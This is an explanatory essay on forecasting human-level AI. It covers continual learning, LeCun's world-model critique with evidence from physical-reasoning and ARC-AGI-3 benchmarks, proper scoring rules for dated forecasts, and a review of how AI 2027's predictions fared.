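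A model can also have the right information in context and still use it poorly. Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. The model produced a cluttered chart with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. A longer context would not have helped. This is only one graphic, but it resembles Patel's experience with his podcast tools, where the difficulty was conveying a sense of what good work looks like.

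Methods such as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization put lessons from mistakes into the model's weights, so the model keeps them. These methods work while a developer is training a model, but more work is needed before a model can learn safely from every customer.

If continual learning needs a breakthrough, the date of that breakthrough is hard to predict. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* counts one major breakthrough, the training of reasoning models, in the two years or so between GPT-4 and o3. If advances of that size arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 63%. If only half of them would solve continual learning, the chance of getting one that does is 39%. According to the essay, AGI probably needed several such advances, so it was hard to imagine before the end of 2028, whereas Khoja and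 Hiscott think one may be enough. AI could also make breakthroughs more frequent by helping with research.

Some milestones might not require continual learning. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed test for TED-AI, a company has three months to prepare its AI for remote-work jobs. That could be long enough to train the AI on an employer's records, so it might pass without learning anything after it starts work. Patel's milestone for 2032 is stricter. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

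## Does human-level performance need a grounded model of the world?

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, has argued for years that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He reasons that people and animals plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and that a generally competent machine needs a model of the world to do the same. LeCun thinks that learning to predict text doesn't supply one, so researchers need a different design. If he is right, forecasters can't date human-level AI by extrapolating the progress of language models, because the design that will reach it may not exist yet.

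### What the argument assumes

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that planning requires a predictive model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds a small-scale model of reality and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. Planning without some such model is hard to imagine, but the model only has to cover what the planner acts on. A programmer has to predict what a change will do to the code, and a tax adviser has to predict how the authorities will treat a deduction, but neither has to predict whether a box will fall off a table.

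LeCun argues against relying on text because a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest text collections contain. Much of everyday physics is also too obvious for anyone to write down. These are good reasons to doubt that text is enough, but they apply less to the leading models of 2026, which also learn from images and practise using tools.

Companies can train the existing design on other kinds of data, so a new design may not be needed even if text isn't enough. To show that one is needed, LeCun also needs evidence that the existing design learns poorly from such data and that another would do better.

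Forecasters who say that AI lacks a world model may mean that it has no internal representation of the world, that it has poor physical and spatial intuition, or that it can't learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The evidence is very different for each of these claims.

### Do models represent the world internally?

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Simple classifiers called probes, trained on the model's internal activity, could identify which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered that activity, the model predicted different moves, so it was using its internal representation of the board.

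Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with a model trained on directions from New York taxi rides. It almost always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist. The model did much worse when the researchers forced it to detour. A model can therefore do well on familiar cases while its picture of the world is badly wrong.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics*, a 2026 study of video models, used simple classifiers called probes to test whether the models' internal activity distinguishes physically possible events from impossible ones. On the IntPhys 2 test, the probes were right roughly 55–68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models therefore carry some information about what is physically possible, though not much that a probe can read.

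These systems have some internal representation of the world, and a forecast should consider whether it is accurate enough for the work.

### Physical and spatial intuition

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which objects stop existing when hidden, change shape, jump from place to place or pass through one another. Each scene has four videos, two of each kind. In one scene, a ball rolls along a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle. Rolling straight on is possible only if the path is clear, so an AI can't get the answer from the ball's motion alone.

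People judged 96.4% of the videos in the main set correctly, by majority vote among three raters. The best language model tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each AI's best result from multiple runs. In July 2026, *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 48–50% for four open models when asked directly. Supplying descriptions of the scene and relevant physical rules raised the best score to only about 54%. One of the four called most events plausible whatever the video showed. There seems to be no published result for the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger than these four.

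*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that does include some leading models. Its 522 questions about images and videos are ones any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the 25 models tested in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released.

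This is a large gap, and much of it may come from poor vision. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% came from wrong inferences about things the image didn't show, which is closer to what LeCun has in mind. Only 5% were reasoning errors.

Khoja and Hiscott give similar evidence from 2025. On a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. An engineer found that enlarging the grid in a logic puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at solving it. If the main problem is vision, better training on images might solve it without a new design.

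### Learning an unfamiliar environment

The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved. The AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, gives the score for each completed level as

(h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline. The score has a cap slightly above 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets only 4%. This makes progress look more sudden than it is, because an AI that is still learning to finish levels efficiently gets almost no credit.

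The human score of 100% means that people can solve every environment, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily complete them all. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them completed.

The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July, then 100% for GPT-6.2, 99% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 98% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Three companies have closed the gap, though many smaller models still score below 10%.

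The test software lowered the scores of earlier models as well as GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the official software, but scored higher than Claude Opus 5 when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and summarised older material. GPT-6's score in the current list matches its result with preserved reasoning, so the other recent scores may also depend on preserving reasoning.

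The way GPT-6 Astra plays is also evidence against LeCun's claim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the AI wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In a separate experiment where it could also write and run code, it wrote programs to find routes through a maze with guards, handle combat and predict where patrols would go, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Those programs are a model that predicts the effects of actions, and the AI built it from experience without a new kind of neural network.

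The paper raises the possibility that companies train on large numbers of similar puzzles. While solving an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 used the test's colour numbering without being given it, which suggests that it had seen such puzzles in training. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and making them unlike the public ones, but companies could still train on invented games of the same general type. Still, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said before the scores rose that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

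The games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than the physical world. Nothing in them moves until the player acts, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to deal with spills, people and objects it can't see clearly. ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can learn the rules of a small, orderly world by acting in it, an ability that helps with unfamiliar software but much less with housework.

### Has general training closed similar gaps?

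Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to improve physical understanding too. They cite the gains on SPACE and also point to MindCube, a test of working out how a scene would look from a new position after seeing only a few views of it. Epoch AI puts human performance on part of MindCube at about 95%. The table adds the two newer tests and shows how much of the gap between AI and people has closed.

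| Test | Earlier score | Later score | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (part of the test) | 43.8% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 70.8% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 88.9% | 60% in 15 months |
| MindCube | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (GPT-5) | about 95% | 37% in 15 months |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, physical and spatial | 26.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 45.8% (GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026) | 94.9% | 28% in under 3 months |
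| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | 100% | all in 8 months |

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of these gains required the kind of design LeCun proposes. That supports Khoja and Hiscott's argument. But the gaps are closing at very different speeds, and fast progress on coloured grids may not carry over to photographs and video.

The third row gives a rough date of July 2027 for models of this line to match people on the physical and spatial questions. This assumes the odds of a correct answer keep rising at the same rate as between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, when they rose about 2.4-fold. But GPT-6 Sol, released between the two, scored only 28.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from a single update, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

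### World models trained on video

Many researchers hope to supply the missing physical knowledge by training AI to predict video. A model that could correctly continue any scene would have to represent, in some sense, how objects behave. Robots could use such a model to test plans before carrying them out. Some systems also let the user act inside the generated scene. For example, Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, produces environments a person can move around in for a few minutes.

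Luo and colleagues tested 11 video models on pairs of scenes that differ just enough to change what should happen next. For example, a box rests a few millimetres short of the point where it would fall off a table, or a few millimetres past it. The model has to continue both scenes correctly. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, but the best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, succeeded on 18.3%. On simulated scenes, no model scored above 5.3%.

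A score below chance is less bad than it sounds, because a model gets no credit for a pair if it shows the box falling in both videos or if its video is unclear. Luo and colleagues therefore also moved objects by the same distance without changing the correct outcome. The video models changed their predictions about as often when the outcome should have stayed the same as when it should have changed, so they weren't tracking what determines the outcome.

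Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model that answered in words, did much better on the same images. It changed its prediction in 61% of cases where the outcome should have changed and in only 15% of cases where it shouldn't have. A coding agent that measured the images did better still, and adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of its 761 predictions. The hard part was reading the positions accurately, and the physics was easy after that. When Luo and colleagues told the video models what would happen, the best one got 73.7% of pairs right, so it could usually draw the correct outcome even though it couldn't work out what that outcome was.

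This is evidence against video generation as a quick remedy, but it doesn't refute LeCun, who also objects to predicting every pixel. Meta's V-JEPA models follow an approach he favours. They predict an abstract representation of the missing part of a video, so they can ignore irrelevant detail. V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, but its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored only 57.5% on the harder IntPhys 2. On the part of IntPhys 2 whose answers Meta keeps secret, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 56.1%.

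Even the high score on the original test may overstate what V-JEPA had learned. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* tested V-JEPA on altered IntPhys videos. Its measure of surprise, which is based on prediction error, rose when the researchers flipped the videos left to right, which breaks no physical law, but not when they turned the videos upside down or played them backwards. V-JEPA responded as expected on another set of videos, so the evidence is mixed. For now, LeCun's criticism of existing models has better support than his proposed replacement.

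### Which forecasts depend on it?

Physical grounding matters most for milestones that include physical work, such as high-level machine intelligence, which has to include plumbing and nursing. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) describes models' poor estimates of size, speed and distance in video as a roadblock to autonomy. A robot or car does need such estimates, but it also needs suitable hardware, which better AI alone doesn't provide.

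Many AGI forecasts cover only cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues, for example, explicitly leave progress in general robotics out of their report. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work by 2030 and, if it can, a 30% chance that robots will be able to do nearly all physical work by then. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 60% if AGI requires only cognitive work, but 18% if it requires physical work too.

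Architects, animators and video editors work at computers but need spatial judgement, so leaving out robots doesn't remove the blocker entirely. An Automated Coder can mostly do without spatial judgement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI needs more of it, though weak spatial judgement would make it fail its proposed test only if that weakness kept AI out of more than 5% of remote-work jobs.

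## How can such a forecast be scored?

A forecast of AGI by 2030 could be right or wrong depending on whether AGI includes physical work. Before anyone knows the outcome, the forecaster has to specify the milestone, the test for it, the date, the judge and any conditions, and give a probability.

### What to fix in advance

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt makes this forecast testable by naming three things such an AI should be able to do: carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote part of research and development in most relevant sciences, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar work. The forecast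 fails if AI clearly can't do any of them by the start of July 2027. Employees of AI companies could judge the first fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best model to itself.

Anthropic gave no probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while other statements say only that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, but personally put the probability at about 6%.

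Greenblatt also worked backwards to earlier checkpoints. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI should have made research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. Checkpoints like these are most useful for judging which side is right when the two sides expect different results.

A forecast's conditions matter because governments or companies may slow AI down. Until August 2026, Lifland and colleagues hadn't made clear whether their dates allowed for this. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming no slowdown. Their forecasts now all assume no slowdown, so if one happens, the forecasts should be treated as void rather than scored as wrong. A forecaster could use this condition to excuse almost any miss, so they should say beforehand what counts as a slowdown, such as a law that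 stops the largest training runs for at least three months.

A condition like this also helps with forecasts that affect their own outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, an observation about the growth of computer chips that became a target for the whole industry. A frightening forecast could instead lead to regulation that delays AI.

If a forecast's wording is vague, the judge has to choose a reading. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's essays by what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, not by the reading that is easiest to defend now. That choice determines the grade for his claim that open-source AI would fade. The best models are still proprietary, but open ones were only three to six months behind, so the scorecard marks the claim "wrong". It also specifies in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for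 two generations of models in a row would reopen the question.

### Making a blocker testable

No result can disprove the claim that "AI lacks real understanding", because its author can always reply that a successful AI only seemed to understand. To make the claim testable, the author has to name something that AI couldn't do without understanding, and a date before which AI won't do it. The table gives some invented examples.

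| Vague blocker | Dated claim that can fail |
|---|---|
| AI lacks real understanding of the physical world | Before 2029, no AI will match people's 96.4% on the main set of IntPhys 2, the test with possible and impossible videos |
| AI can't learn on the job | Before 2029, no AI that gives 500 sales pitches for a new product will improve as much between its first hundred and its last hundred as newly hired salespeople do |
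| AI can't handle messy work | Before 2028, no AI will complete half of the work in the finance tasks of GDPx |

Each claim still needs a judge and a probability, and someone would have to run the sales experiment. A sceptic may object that an AI could pass the video test without real understanding, perhaps because a company had trained it on similar videos. This objection is reasonable if the sceptic makes it beforehand and proposes a better test.

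A forecaster can treat a whole view of AI progress in the same way. According to *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, if AGI was only a few years away in early 2025, there should be at least one major breakthrough a year, and major progress in 2026 on nearly all of the paper's indicators. The indicators include people using AI for longer and longer tasks, and models improving at problems with no clear right answer. Sarma and colleagues propose similar triggers for governments. They would reconsider the case for later dates if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Scoring the second trigger would require defining what counts as half of AI research.

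### Scoring a single probability

A forecast can be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they really believe. Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

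*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits Brier, in 1950, with first looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. The Brier score is

B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p should expect an average penalty of

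q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

The logarithmic score is also proper. As a penalty, it is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The table applies both rules to two forecasters, one who gave a milestone a 4% chance of arriving by a deadline and one who gave it a 30% chance.

| Forecast | Brier score if it doesn't arrive | Brier score if it arrives | Log score if it doesn't arrive | Log score if it arrives |
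|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

The logarithmic score is much harsher on confident mistakes. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

### Why one result says little

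If the milestone doesn't arrive, a forecaster who said 4% scores far better than one who said 30%, but this is only weak evidence that 4% was the better estimate. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time, so this outcome is only 0.96 / 0.70 = 1.37 times as likely if 4% was right than if 30% was. Someone who began with equal trust in both estimates should now be 58% confident in the 4%. If the milestone had arrived, they should have been 88% confident in the 30%.

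A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give 30% happen about 30% of the time, and checking this takes many events. If ten independent events all failed to happen, that would favour a forecast of 4% for each over a forecast of 30% by about 24 to 1. AI milestones aren't independent, though. If the Automated Coder is late, the milestones after it will probably be late too, so ten milestones from one scenario provide much less evidence than ten independent events would.

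Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, because it is a one-time event. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may not be on long, vague ones.

Overconfidence can be visible before any results are in. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how AI would rank against people in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

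### Scoring a whole range of dates

A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution has answered "will it have arrived by then?" for every date. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all those answers:

CRPS = ∫ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

F(s) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by date s, and t is the date it arrives. The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that if a forecaster puts all of the probability on one date, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that date and t.

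The logarithmic score for a date is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual date. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) points out that this score gives no credit for near misses, whereas the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards probability placed close to the actual date.

Forecasters who publish only one date should make it a median. A judge can then score it by how many years it is off, because forecasters minimise their expected error by reporting their true median. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) say in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* that no such method exists for a modal year, like the one in the title of *AI 2027*.

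Most AGI milestones are still in the future, so t is unknown. The solution is to stop adding at today's date, τ:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

Until the milestone arrives, the first term is 0, so the penalty is F(s)² summed over all times s up to today. The logarithmic version is −ln(1 − F(τ)), which depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the milestone arriving by now. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) gives the general principle, which is to cut off the forecast in the same way as the data and then apply an ordinary proper score.

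The next table uses invented forecasts for a milestone that arrives in 2029. Each forecast's total is the sum of one Brier score per year, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| End of year | Early forecaster's probability | Penalty so far | Late forecaster's probability | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 2027 | 50% | 0.26 | 5% | 0.003 |
| 2028 | 70% | 0.75 | 15% | 0.03 |
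| 2029 | 80% | 0.79 | 30% | 0.52 |
| 2030 | 90% | 0.80 | 45% | 0.82 |

The late forecaster is far ahead at the end of 2028 but slightly behind two years later. Until a milestone arrives, this method always favours whoever gave it a lower probability of having arrived by then, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score. The score is still proper, because honest forecasters do best on average, but an early lead on one milestone is weak evidence of better forecasting.

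Scoring only the AI milestones that have already arrived would be worse, because it would favour people who expect everything early. Taggart and colleagues simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster used all the available information correctly, and another had the same information but expected failures too soon. The second forecaster scored better when Taggart and colleagues counted only the products that failed within four months. The first scored better when they included every product and cut the forecasts off properly.

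Questions such as "will this happen before 2030?" create another problem if a platform averages each forecaster's score over time. They can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. If scoring stopped at an early yes, forecasters could raise their average scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by counting the days between an early yes and the planned closing date as zeros in the average.

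### Measuring the pace of a scenario

These rules don't apply directly to a single scenario like *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimates how fast events are moving compared with the story. For a level of progress that AI has reached, the pace multiplier is

pace = time predicted / time taken

If the scenario has AI reaching a certain level after 6 months and it actually takes 9, the pace is 6/9, or 0.67x. If AI hasn't reached that level yet, the judge can compare the time elapsed so far with the time the scenario gave for reaching AI's current level. If 12 months have passed and the scenario had AI at its current level after 8, the pace is 8/12, also 0.67x.

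The multiplier makes sense only if events are roughly following the scenario. It also isn't a proper score, because it ignores how likely the writers thought the scenario was.

The overall pace depends on how the judge combines indicators. Suppose a scenario contains three predictions about computing power, all running at 1x, and one about coding ability, running at 0.5x. The average is 0.875x if each prediction counts equally, but 0.75x if each category does. Seven of the AI Futures Project's 15 predictions were about computing power. The project weighted by category, which gave a slower pace, because it considered the main uncertainty to be what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

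The score depends just as much on the choice of indicator. METR's benchmark would give a faster pace than Naam's figures for real work inside OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues suspect they chose a poor measure of public interest in AI, because their survey shows no increase even though AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

The judge also needs a fixed curve to compare against. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04x the pace of one curve from its model, but 0.66x the pace of the mistaken curve it had published.

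A wrong starting point can distort the pace too. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.6x in a year, but later evidence suggests it rose from 1.1x to 1.3x. The pace is zero if judged by level, because uplift has only just reached the scenario's starting point, but 0.67x if judged by growth, because uplift rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3. The AI Futures Project had this problem when it lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and says its grade for uplift is arguably too harsh as a result. The clearest solution is to report the error in the starting level separately from the pace.

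Benchmarks stop being useful once scores approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s. A judge has to drop or replace such tests, but should set the rule for doing so in advance, because dropping a slow indicator raises the average even if AI hasn't sped up. Lifland and colleagues' August estimate left out their mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had been much too high, so it isn't directly comparable with their February estimate.

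A forecaster can get a new date by dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace. A milestone due 24 months after publication would take 36 months at 0.67x. Small differences in pace matter, since the same milestone would take 32 months at 0.75x and 40 months at 0.6x. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 at 60%.

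This assumes that the average pace so far will continue. Suppose AI reaches the level forecast for month 6 after 9 months, and the level forecast for month 12 after 15. The average pace is 0.8x, but the recent pace is 1x. Growth in inputs such as computing power and staff may also change. In February, stretching the timeline put the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Early results also provide little evidence about whether progress will accelerate as sharply as the scenario assumes.

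### Scoring drivers and blockers

A forecaster can get the date right for the wrong reason. For example, someone might predict that larger base models will produce an Automated Coder in 2028, and it might arrive that year because of better reasoning training instead. Later forecasts based on the forecaster's explanation may fail.

It is fairly easy to check whether a driver grew as predicted. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites an audit by Nathan Delisle that found rough support for Aschenbrenner's growth rates for computing power and algorithms, though individual models were up to about a factor of three above or below the trend. The audit doesn't establish how much either driver contributed to what AI can do.

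To find out how much one driver contributes, a company could remove it and see how much of the gain disappears, for example by training a model with this year's algorithms but last year's computing power. Outsiders can look for a pattern that the driver should produce. If reasoning training only works where answers are easy to check, AI should improve much faster at mathematics than at marketing. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes this pattern in its slow scenario, but in its fast scenario the training extends to tasks without clear answers.

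How much AI helps with its own development is harder to check because companies hold the best evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of it from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thinks the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for access, so some critics doubt it can hold the company to account. Forecasters who want to score predictions about AI's contribution should agree beforehand whether to accept METR's estimate as the result.

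A claim that a blocker must fall first can turn out in four ways:

| | Milestone arrives by the deadline | Milestone doesn't arrive by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker removed | Fits the claim, but removing the blocker may not have been necessary | Something else was holding AI back |
| Blocker still there | The claim was wrong | Fits the claim, but another blocker may be responsible |

For example, if AI took over nearly all remote jobs without retaining anything it learned after release, continual learning would not have been necessary.

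Forecasters can also say how much a blocker matters by giving two conditional probabilities. Someone might give TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if developers solve continual learning by the end of 2028, and 15% if they don't. Only one of these forecasts can be scored. If continual learning is still unsolved at the end of 2028 and TED-AI doesn't arrive by 2030, the 15% gets a Brier score of 0.0225 and the 60% remains untested. Even if both numbers are accurate, the blocker may not cause the difference between them, because faster AI research in general could bring both continual learning and TED-AI sooner.

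### Checking how forecasts change

A judge can check a forecaster's revisions before the outcome is known. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision from what they already know, so someone who gives 30% today but expects to give 40% next month should already be giving 40%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents.

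The expected change in a forecast should be zero. A forecaster whose estimate is 20% might see an 80% chance that it will drop to 15% and a 20% chance that it will rise to 40%. A drop is more likely, but the possible rise is larger, and the average is still 20%.

For this reason, a median date that keeps moving later isn't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) gives the formula for updating a distribution when an event fails to happen in period t:

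new P(x) = P(x) / (1 − P(t))

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. If 2027 passes without it, the chance for each remaining year rises to 11.1%, and the median moves from the end of 2031 to mid-2032. The chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 44%. The forecaster could have predicted that this drop was likely, but it is balanced by the 10% chance that the milestone would have arrived in 2027, which would have raised the probability to 100%. A fair test therefore uses the probability of arrival by a fixed date rather than the median.

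*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this principle into a statistical test. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π). For a sound forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 30% and then to 60% has a movement of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, but their uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. Many forecasts with this pattern would suggest overreaction to news.

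One forecaster's record is rarely enough to judge whether their revisions are rational. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that for someone who starts at 50%, the squared changes in probability would have to add up to about 1.3 before a judge could call the revisions irrational with 95% confidence. That would take about 33 changes of 20 percentage points each. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, as we would expect from a rational forecaster, but far too few times to pass or fail this test.

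The test can detect smaller errors when it is applied to many forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) also accounts for the strength of the news, and finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

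In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the forecasters who moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic had reacted too little to what AI companies had already said, and should have made much of that change months before. If so, an observer could have predicted which way they would move. But this is easy to say afterwards. A critic could test it by recording, before the next big piece of evidence, which way and how far they expect each forecaster to move.

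## How have the forecasts done so far?

No AI has clearly reached any of the milestones in these forecasts, so nobody can score the predicted dates yet. But forecasters have also made smaller predictions about benchmark scores, revenue and research speed, and the target dates for many of these have passed.

### The grades of *AI 2027*

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with what happened in 2025. Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but individual results varied widely.

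| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speedup of software research | 1x pace | 0.17x pace |

The software score rose from 72% to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

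In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65, the average pace across categories, gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a pace of 75% and a takeoff from August 2027 to December 2028, which ends about seven months earlier.

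Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 also held up. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them, while coding agents became much more useful. Some of these predictions were easy, and the group admits that one passage, on how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when it published the story. The scenario more clearly overestimated the leader's advantage. It puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the group estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. With so small a lead, a company has much less room to slow down the way OpenBrain does in one of the endings.

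The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu, a former Google engineer, says that Kurzweil's often-cited 86% accuracy falls to 7% when someone checks the same predictions. *AI 2027* has had at least one early outside check. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. It called this only a month's delay, but taking six months to cover five months of the scenario is 0.83 times the predicted pace.

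The grade of 17% for AI's speedup of research was the most disputed. A post on the blog Second Thoughts gave it more weight than the 65%, because the forecast depends on how much AI accelerates its own development. Kokotajlo replied that most of the shortfall came from the lower starting point. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speedup directly, so the grade compares one educated guess with another. He also said that valuations, which were at 44% of the predicted pace when the group graded them, were about on trend a few months later.

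By August 2026 the group put the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. It thought the section on coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was less so. As far as the group could tell, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. Leading American companies were also not secure against the kinds of attackers the scenario's OpenBrain can keep out. The forecast of growing public concern had the largest numerical error.

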